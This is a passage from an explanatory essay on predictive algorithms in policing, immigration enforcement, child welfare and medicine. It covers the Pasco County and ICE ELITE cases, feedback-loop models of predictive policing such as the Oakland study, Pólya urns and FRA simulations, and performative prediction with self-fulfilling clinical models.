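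The office also dismissed the former deputies as disgruntled employees, and some of them were suing it. Documents from a separate lawsuit later supported their account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, which represented the residents who sued, quotes an email in which a deputy described the goal as getting people "to move away or go to prison." In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff admitted that the home visits had violated constitutional protections covering searches, family association and due process. His admissions did not cover the use of school and child-welfare records. He also promised never to resume the programme, and 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case* put the payment at $105,000.

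### From health records to immigration raids

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a newer system called ELITE, built by the software company Palantir, which shows people ICE might deport as pins on a map. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* explains that an officer can open a file on each person, with a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be at the address. Officers can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood and view everyone inside it.

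This score does not forecast harm, so ELITE is not a crime-prediction system, but it does use data collected for other purposes. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the system in January 2026 and reported that it receives addresses from the federal health department. Fortune (2026) reported that ELITE's sources include Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Patients who gave an address to see a doctor may therefore have helped immigration officers find them.

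ICE may also have changed how it uses the address score, from checking where one person lives to choosing which neighbourhood to raid. In a court case about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer testified that officers used the app to find areas with many potential targets. The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* quotes the officer's testimony that they would go somewhere denser rather than to a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there.

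Suppose a block has 20 pins, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Dense blocks are therefore appealing targets, because a raid will probably find someone on the list even though, on average, 18 of the 20 addresses will be wrong. Officers who knock on every door will mostly meet people who aren't on the list.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, describes ELITE more narrowly, as a tool that produces standardised address data, according to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026). The department says ELITE is not meant to be a principal basis for decisions with legal effects, and so does not apply the stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. Palantir has also said that the software is not meant for prioritising places where many people could be detained, according to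 *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a blog post strongly critical of the company. Yet the system's user guide, as quoted by The New Republic, calls it "a targeting tool" for identifying and prioritising "high-value targets".

If officers choose neighbourhoods by the density of pins, ELITE selects targets under the counterfactual test, because they would go to different streets if the pins were different. This holds whether or not the department considers the score a principal basis for an arrest. But the officer's testimony is direct evidence only about Oregon. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public still does not know how accurate the system is, how ICE trains people to use it, or what part it plays in arrests. The claim that it drives neighbourhood sweeps nationwide is an inference from its design and a small amount of testimony.

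Access to the app appears to be wide. Five ICE officials told Karl Loftus that it is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One recently hired officer says in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) that recruits could use it before they had full background clearance. The government has not published the legally required privacy assessment for the app.

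### Limits on use in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which already had a risk score on its child-abuse hotline, tried to deal with these problems before it introduced a second model. Its planned Babies and Families programme would score families with newborns at one hospital, where about 6,000 women give birth each year. It would offer extra support to 240 families with high scores, and they could refuse it. The county wanted to reach families before a crisis, since about 65% of the children who died had never been referred to its human services department.

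The county commissioned three ethics reviews. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, advised it to pledge that it would use the model only to offer voluntary support, and never to start an investigation or inform any use of its coercive powers. He also wanted to make the scores harder to reuse:

- The software should replace any score too low to qualify for a service with the word "Ineligible".
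- Staff should delete a score once they have no planned use for it.
- If they need to keep some record, they should make it as coarse as possible, such as a note that the family is a priority for another offer of help.

In Chicago, by contrast, every officer could look up scores, which came with no specified action. The department had not updated some of these scores for more than two years.

Veale recognised that deletion alone could not guarantee much. The county would probably keep a copy of the model for audits and would still have the family's records, and anyone with both could recalculate the score. He therefore recommended a binding public promise that outsiders could enforce and that officials could not change without announcing it. He pointed to Britain, where critics had accused the authorities of function creep for using school data in immigration enforcement.

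Even if the county kept the score private, the offer of help could lead to an investigation. A family that accepts support sees more of the county's workers, who may notice a problem and report it, and the same county can remove children from their parents. Veale considered this risk common to all protective services, but asked the county to monitor whether scored families faced more referrals and data collection.

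He wrote his review before the programme began, so it cannot show whether the limits have held. Access logs would show whether staff had looked up scores for other reasons, but not whether someone had recalculated them elsewhere. The county's proposed trial could help measure the indirect risk by randomly assigning about 110 high-scoring families a year to ordinary services only. If families offered extra support were later investigated more often than this group, the offer itself would probably be the cause. Equal rates would not rule out this effect, because the support might also prevent some abuse and so offset any investigations caused by closer surveillance.

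## How records of past actions steer the next forecast

A family that caseworkers visit often will have more entries in a county's files than a similar family that nobody visits, even if both treat their children the same way. If developers fit the next model to those files, the family with more entries may get a higher score and still more visits. Those visits add more entries, so where an agency has looked in the past can influence where it looks next.

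Records of past patrols can shape a crime forecast even if the amount of crime stays the same. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and officers notice one deal for every four hours they patrol in either district. If they spend 80 hours in the first district and 20 in the second, they will record 20 deals in the first and 5 in the second. A department that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will again send 80% of them to the first district, and its records will seem to justify that decision.

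Researchers have studied this loop mostly in place-based predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that officers can patrol there. Police were already doing something similar by hand, called hot-spot policing, when they sent patrols to places with many recent crimes. The best-known software is PredPol, which borrows its method from the study of earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that makes others nearby more likely for a while. The forecast rate of crime in a small area at time t is

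λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's usual rate and the sum runs over past incidents at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast at once, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. Over time, each one adds θ expected incidents in total. The formula uses only incidents that the police know about, so anything that makes officers record more crime in an area also raises its forecast.

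### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. Lum and Isaac built a simulated population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

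Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square on a grid of the city. If officers had followed the forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly the same across these groups.

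That result shows that old records influence new forecasts, but there was no loop because the simulated patrols added nothing to the data. Lum and Isaac tested for a loop separately. Each day, they increased the number of crimes observed in the flagged squares by 20% and gave the algorithm the enlarged records on the following days. The gap between the forecasts for flagged squares and those for the rest of the city kept growing, compared with a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a loop can arise in this algorithm but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

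Some readers objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. She adds that the simulated loop does not depend on the map, which is correct because the extra 20% went to whichever squares the algorithm flagged. But the comparison with true drug use does depend on the map, and so does the claim that the police records were so far off to begin with.

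### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the problem simple enough to prove theorems about. In the model, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents on record there. If the officer sees a crime, it is added to the record.

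Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn. The urn holds a red ball for every incident recorded in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore A's share of future patrols. Ensign and colleagues generously assume that an officer who visits an area finds crime there at its true rate.

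Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, so every visit has the same chance λ of finding a crime. If the share of red balls is p, the officer adds a red ball with probability pλ and a black one with probability (1 − p)λ. On average, a share p of the new balls will be red, whatever p is, so the urn has no tendency to move towards an even split. Chance changes the share most early on, when there are few balls, and less as the urn fills up.

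The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of red and black balls as its two parameters. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 80 red and 20 black, the final share will average 80%, and 19 times out of 20 it will lie between about 72% and 87%. The officer never learns that the areas are alike, but would have if they had ignored the record and chosen where to patrol each morning by tossing a fair coin.

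Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. The proportion of new balls that are red is

0.10p / (0.10p + 0.11(1 − p)).

When p is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is the correct split, since A has 10/21 of the crime. But once the red share of the urn falls to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, because the officer now visits A less often and also finds less crime there than in B. Once the share falls to 45.2%, only 42.9% of new balls are red. The proportion of red is always smaller among the new balls than in the urn, so the share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that it falls to zero, so every patrol ends up in B, even though B has only a tenth more crime than A.

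The error comes from counting the difference between the areas twice. Area B gets more records because each visit there finds slightly more crime, and also because it gets more visits.

The proof establishes where the model ends up but not how quickly, and convergence can be extremely slow. On the model's average path, A's count grows as the 10/11 power of B's. Starting from equal counts, B's count would have to grow about 86-fold before A's share of patrols fell to 40%, and about 31-billion-fold before it fell to 10%. With crime rates this close, a police force that kept all its old records would never get near the end point.

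Patrols shift towards the busier area much faster when the difference in crime is larger. They also shift faster when old records are dropped, because those records no longer hold each area's share of patrols steady. PredPol trains on records from a limited period, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of vanishing every day. They took two areas from the Oakland data with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, its share moved towards 100%.

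### Adding reports from residents

Police also learn about crime from people who call them, and these reports come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues add them to the model with a weight w_r, and give incidents that officers discover a weight w_d, with the two adding up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which an officer on the spot discovers incidents, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. If A's share of patrols is x, the expected additions to the record each day are:

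- for A, w_d·d_A·x + w_r·r_A
- for B, w_d·d_B·(1 − x) + w_r·r_B

The share stops moving when A's part of the additions equals x. Writing Δ for w_d(d_B − d_A) and R for w_r(r_A + r_B), this condition becomes

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r·r_A = 0,

and the solution at which the urn settles is

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r·r_A/Δ), where ν = ½ + R/(2Δ).

If the crime rates are again 10% and 11%, residents report crime at these rates too, and the two kinds of incident have equal weight, then Δ is 0.005, R is 0.105 and ν is 11. A's share is therefore 11 − √111, or 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. The table gives the results for other weights.

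| Weight on incidents that officers discover | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports from residents weaken the loop but cannot remove it. The formula supports this conclusion, though an error of about one percentage point is probably smaller than many other errors in police data. The loop does serious damage only when nearly all the records are of crimes that officers discovered themselves, as with drug possession, which rarely has a victim to call the police.

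The error also grows with the gap in crime rates. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights give the busier one 59.9% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. When Ensign and colleagues paired the busier area with a randomly chosen one that had 2.36 incidents a day, the correct share was 61.0%, but the formula gives 65.9%. They point out that this is a problem for the software's users, because forecasts are most useful where crime rates differ a lot.

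### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose throwing away some of the discovered incidents. When an officer finds a crime in one area, the department adds it to the data with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of patrols, the department keeps 10% of the incidents that officers discover there and 90% of those they discover in B.

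If A and B have equal crime rates, the officer finds crime in A on 0.9λ of days and in B on 0.1λ of days. The department keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves 0.09λ for each, so the records now show equal crime in both areas. In general, the kept incidents arrive at rates of p(1 − p)λ_A and p(1 − p)λ_B, so their ratio matches the ratio of true crime rates regardless of where the patrols went. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

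The department gives less weight only to what officers discover. It keeps every report from residents at full weight, including those from the area the officer did not visit.

A department could apply this filter without access to the software's internal workings, because it only has to change the data it feeds in. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, simulating a year of patrols 300 times with forecasts based on the previous 180 days. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. With it, the split moved around the correct level but was still noisy. Some of that noise probably comes from discarding data. When patrols are split 90 to 10 and crime rates are equal, the filter throws out 82% of the incidents that officers discover.

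The correction assumes that the department knows how likely it was to send a patrol to each area and correctly labels each incident as discovered or reported. Patrols must also sometimes visit every area, because no weighting can recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. Most importantly, officers must find crime at its true rate once they arrive. If they stop and search people in A but only drive through B, they will find more crime per visit in A, and the filter will preserve the difference as if it were real. Ensign and colleagues accept that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail once the model accounts for this.

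They also assume that an area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. A chief who wants to prevent as much crime as possible might instead concentrate patrols in the places with the most crime. The loop would still harm that chief's decisions, because it distorts the evidence about which places those are.

### Where the loop fits among others

"Feedback loop" can refer to several different processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by what the decision changes:

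- In a sampling loop, decisions change who comes forward. People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, so its makers get even less data from speakers like them.
- In an individual loop, decisions change the real characteristics of the people or places being assessed, as when a news feed shifts its readers' opinions.
- In a feature loop, decisions change only the measurements used to assess people. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score.
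- In an ML model loop (the letters stand for machine learning), decisions determine which cases developers can use to train or test later models.
- In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result that the model was forecasting. A lender who charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely.

Pagan and colleagues give predictive policing as an example of an ML model loop, because police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Similarly, lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and employers learn how well people work only if they hire them. A patrol that also deters burglars adds an individual loop, because it changes the area's true crime rate.

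Under this classification, there is no ML model loop if new data arrive in the same way whatever the agency decides. Burglary victims' calls to the police meet this condition, at least if seeing more patrols does not make people more or less willing to call. Arrests made during patrols do not, because they depend on where the agency sends officers.

Records of past actions can also steer forecasts about people. In Pasco County, appearing in police reports could raise a person's score, so deputies who filed a report after each visit would have helped keep that score high.

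### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulations

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied the feedback loop using invented cities, where it could set the true amount of crime. The agency assumed that police record only a third of crimes and that a patrol makes them five times as likely to detect one.

FRA started with two districts that had equal crime but received 20% and 80% of patrols. When a simple rule sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, roughly as expected from the urn model. When FRA replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, the district that had started with more patrols was getting all of them after about 40 weeks.

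The machine-learning version eventually sent every patrol to one district, even when the districts started out equal. In FRA's ten runs, this was the first district five times and the second five times. It took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. According to FRA, this happened because machine-learning methods can pick up chance differences in the data and amplify them. Logistic regression, another common method, behaved the same way.

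The agency also varied how much crime residents reported and how visible it was. Equal reporting rates in both districts weakened the loop. But when true crime was nearly equal and residents of one district reported it at more than twice the rate of the other, most patrols could end up in the district with slightly less crime. With no reporting, patrols could go to the district where crime was easier to see (street dealing rather than tax evasion, for example), even if it had less crime overall.

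A more realistic simulation used 25 neighbourhoods and an earthquake-based forecasting model like PredPol's, and sent most patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked areas. True crime was the same everywhere, but five neighbourhoods had historical records about 50% higher than the rest. After a simulated year, forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the others. In another run, the historical records matched true crime exactly, but the forecasts still came to overstate crime in the top-ranked areas, so correcting the old data would not have prevented the loop.

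The starting point mattered more in one set of FRA's results than in the other. With two districts, the initial split of patrols seemed to matter least of the factors tested, but with 25 neighbourhoods, the historical records dominated the outcome. The rule for allocating patrols probably explains much of the difference. A neighbourhood just below the cut-off for hot spots gets few patrols, so police have little chance to record the incidents that would lift it above the cut-off.

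FRA states that its simulations leave out most of what police do. Nobody in them questions a forecast or moves a patrol after a complaint. A real police chief would presumably notice the problem well before half the city had no officers. Smaller distortions are harder to catch, and the simulations do not reliably estimate how large those would be in practice.

### When victims report the crimes

Companies that sell this software can reasonably reply to the Oakland study that they do not forecast drug crime. PredPol said in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it left out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In Los Angeles, police used its method to forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the public reports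 most such crimes, so any loop that formed would lead police towards places where people were asking for help.

Lum answers that crime reports are biased too. Neighbourhoods differ in how readily people call the police, and software trained on the calls will reproduce the difference. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-authors that supports her. Akpinar's team simulated crimes in the city, then removed some to match how often victims in each district said they reported crime. The software predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true amount of crime.

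But forecasts can be biased without a feedback loop. The Bogotá study did not simulate patrols, so its forecasts could not feed back into the crime data. If residents of one district report half as large a share of their burglaries as residents of another, the forecasts will be wrong every year, but the error need not grow. The companies' reply is therefore a fairly strong answer to the charge that their forecasts reinforce themselves, but a weak one to the charge that they are biased.

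It also protects only departments that exclude incidents that officers discover themselves. Chicago's risk scores, by contrast, drew on arrests. Lum notes that in 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, asked entrants in a forecasting contest to predict drug crime from past police data.

The Oakland study also didn't examine any forecasts that police had actually received, as The Markup (2021) points out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that a later investigation did, and that it found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. That pattern could come from a feedback loop, from differences in reporting or from differences in crime, and we can't tell which from a map of forecasts alone.

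### The Los Angeles experiment

Brantingham and colleagues used a field experiment, which gave them better evidence than a simulation. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others. The map for each day was assigned at random, and the officers did not know which kind they had.

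The ethnic make-up of the people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not differ significantly in two divisions and were slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. However, officers made about twice as many arrests inside boxes the algorithm had chosen as inside the other boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm finding places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

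Two of the three researchers were founders and directors of PredPol, and their financial interest is a reason for caution. But because the assignment was random, the comparison is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not change the ethnic mix of arrests much over those months.

The experiment provides little evidence about feedback, though. Semsar and colleagues note that it did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software. The design would also have hidden a feedback loop, because officers switched between the two maps from day to day within the same divisions, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence both kinds of map later. Any resulting distortion would tend to appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. If the analysts' choices were already skewed, an algorithm that matched them would be skewed too.

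Arrests inside the boxes doubled, but this did not necessarily raise the next day's forecast, because the Los Angeles forecasts used reported crimes. Had the police trained the same software on arrests, the extra arrests would have made the boxes look more dangerous, and officers would have returned to them.

It is less clear whether the patrols reduced crime. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that a randomised evaluation of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime.

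### More neighbourhoods and real records

The urn model has only two areas and no seasonal changes in crime, so its prediction of a steady slide towards one area may not hold in a real city. Semsar and colleagues checked this with records from Baltimore, whose police began using predictive software around 2018.

The researchers simulated 300 days from the start of 2019, with either 40 or 400 officers spread across the city's neighbourhoods. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so three officers together would detect 87.5%. In some runs, the software received data only on detected crimes, and in others it also received reports from victims, who reported 40% of all crimes. The researchers used either all types of crime or aggravated assault alone, which made eight settings, and ran each 20 times. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of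 ordinary hot-spot mapping, one using the past month's crimes and the other at least a year's.

The loop appeared under PredPol in all eight settings, with the distribution of police across neighbourhoods becoming more unequal over time. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. So older methods are vulnerable too, and using a longer history seems to slow the loop, as it does in the urn model. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was still the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, and it usually spread police more evenly than the others. Semsar and colleagues warn that it might lose this advantage over a longer period, because its bias was growing faster.

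They also found that when reported crime shifted to new places, patrols followed, and the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods sometimes shrank for a while. PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used data on all crimes. The Oakland result therefore does not reliably show which group will be over-policed in another city.

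Semsar and colleagues recommend that authorities run simulations of this kind for their own cities. Such a simulation could warn a department that its patrols are likely to bunch together. However, the Baltimore study treated existing police records as the full set of crimes and assumed that people report crime equally often in every neighbourhood. If the police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods for years, the simulation would omit those crimes too.

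## Forecasts that cause or prevent what they predict

Even if police recorded every crime, a forecast could change how much crime there was. Officers who act on it may deter a burglary or provoke a fight, and developers then train the next model on outcomes the last one helped produce.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if that makes the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return.

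Economists worried about forecasts changing their own outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells their argument. Suppose a pollster's forecast p leads to an actual vote share R(p), both between 0 and 1, and a small change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. At p = 0 the vote cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. A pollster who publishes that figure will be right, even though a different forecast would have changed the result.

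### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a source that stays the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution uses the model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case Z. A model's performative risk is then

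PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

which is its average error in the world that its own use creates.

Suppose a district averages 10 clashes a month between police and residents when none are forecast, and each forecast clash adds half a clash on average because the police send more officers. The police start with a forecast of 0 and see 10 clashes. They retrain the model, forecast 10 and see 15. The next forecast is 15, which leads to 17.5 clashes, and the numbers keep rising towards 20. At 20 the forecast is right and retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no error, but half of the clashes happen only because the police forecast them.

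Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own use would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast, which minimizes the average squared error, is 66.7%, although the true chance is then only 63.3%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin slightly more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.2344 to 0.2333. The gain is tiny,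 but it shows that a forecaster can sometimes reduce error by changing the outcome instead of describing it correctly.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the model's influence, meaning the furthest the distribution of data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change, and γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the district with the clashes, using squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance from the stable value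 of 20 halves each round, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5.

If each forecast clash led to two more instead of half of one, the forecasts would run 0, 10, 30, 70 and keep growing.

Thresholds also break the condition, because a tiny change in a score can cause a large change in what officials do. Suppose police visit anyone whose forecast risk of shooting someone is at least 50%, and one man will shoot someone unless they visit him. If his forecast is 100%, they visit and he shoots no one. The retrained model then gives him 0%, they stay away, and he shoots someone. Retraining keeps switching his forecast between 100% and 0%, and no forecast would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a stable model may not exist.

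Later work offers two ways to address this problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on proofs that a random mixture of models can be stable no matter how the data change in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast is again possible if it is conditional on the variables through which it affects the outcome. For the man above, the forecast "he will shoot someone if nobody visits, and will not if somebody does" is true however the police act on it.

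*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model. This happens when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, so it is possible even where the convergence condition holds.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital forecasts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken it away from the patients it helped and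 kept giving it to those it did not help.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Now 60 with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do, so 20 more patients die. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above others, nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference between the two groups' survival rates has grown.

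van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen. They assume that patients fall into two groups, that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and that it now treats only the group the model selects. They count a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and as harmful if one group's outcomes get worse. The table gives their result, leaving out cases where nothing changed.

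| Patients now treated | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at low risk | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at low risk | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that starts treating high-risk patients successfully should therefore expect the model's AUC to fall. If managers mistake the fall for a fault and withdraw the model, patients will lose the benefit. High accuracy on the original data does not prevent these harms. In simulations, the researchers found harmful self-fulfilling models even with ordinary treatment effects, and some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

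Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, at least at first. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a 40% forecast, 40% have the outcome. The hospital's model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes, because doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only for patients whom it does not affect.

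Retraining removes this warning. A new model fitted to the latest records would forecast survival rates of 60% and 20% for the two groups. Doctors would withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, and 20% of them would survive, as forecast. The new model would be calibrated and stable, and the harmful policy would continue.

The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, and real ones rarely treat everyone or no one. The study proves that monitoring can miss this harm, but without patient data it could not estimate how often this happens. But doctors do use forecasts this way. Some scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to stop them over-treating patients who are likely to die soon. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise American and European medical regulators, whose guidance on monitoring deals mostly with predictive performance.

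### When prevention hides the risk

A successful intervention can lead the next model to underestimate a serious risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. A model detects the risk, doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. Developers then fit a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. The new model underestimates the drug's risk, and doctors who rely on it may leave patients on the drug. In the same way, flu may look like a minor threat in a country where most people have had the vaccine.

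The first model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for people with characteristics X. Its replacement estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the average outcome when staff see and act on the first model's score, ρ₀. Once the hospital switches to the new score, staff stop acting on ρ₀, so the new score is wrong from the first day it is used.

Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without help, and staff do more for patients with higher scores, so that each percentage point of score cuts the risk by half a point. The first score is 40%, and acting on it lowers the risk to 20%. The retrained model then gives a score of 20%, so staff do less and the risk rises to 30%. Further retraining gives scores of 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the scores eventually settle at about 26.7%. That final score is accurate for patients who get the help it prompts, but it understates by a third the risk they would face without help.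 Their risk is also higher than the 20% patients faced when staff acted on the first score.

If each percentage point in the score lowered the risk by one percentage point, the scores would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that if higher scores lead to more intervention and more intervention lowers risk, retrained scores move up and down around one value. They settle there if the response to the score is weak enough, and otherwise end up alternating between two values. Even when the scores settle, the resulting interventions do not generally prevent as much harm as the same budget could if spent differently.

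Liley and colleagues also show that better statistical methods can appear to perform worse once people act on the scores. An organisation might then reject an improved model because of the effects of the old one. Their analysis assumes that each round begins with new patients and that earlier interventions have worn off, an assumption that fits a short course of treatment better than surgery.

### What an agency can learn after acting

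When staff act on a forecast, they see what happened with the action but not what would have happened without it. More data of the same kind do not solve this. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) consider a fixed model that always gives the same score to people with the same characteristics. Analysts cannot use data from such a model to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the characteristics. They can sometimes recover the score's effect if the scores contain some randomness, or if they come in coarse steps, so that very similar people get different scores.

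Doctors face a severe form of this problem after cardiac arrests. When they withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ten models that predict recovery but treat these unknown outcomes differently. The models performed almost identically on patients whose outcomes were known, so the usual accuracy test provided no basis for choosing among them for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

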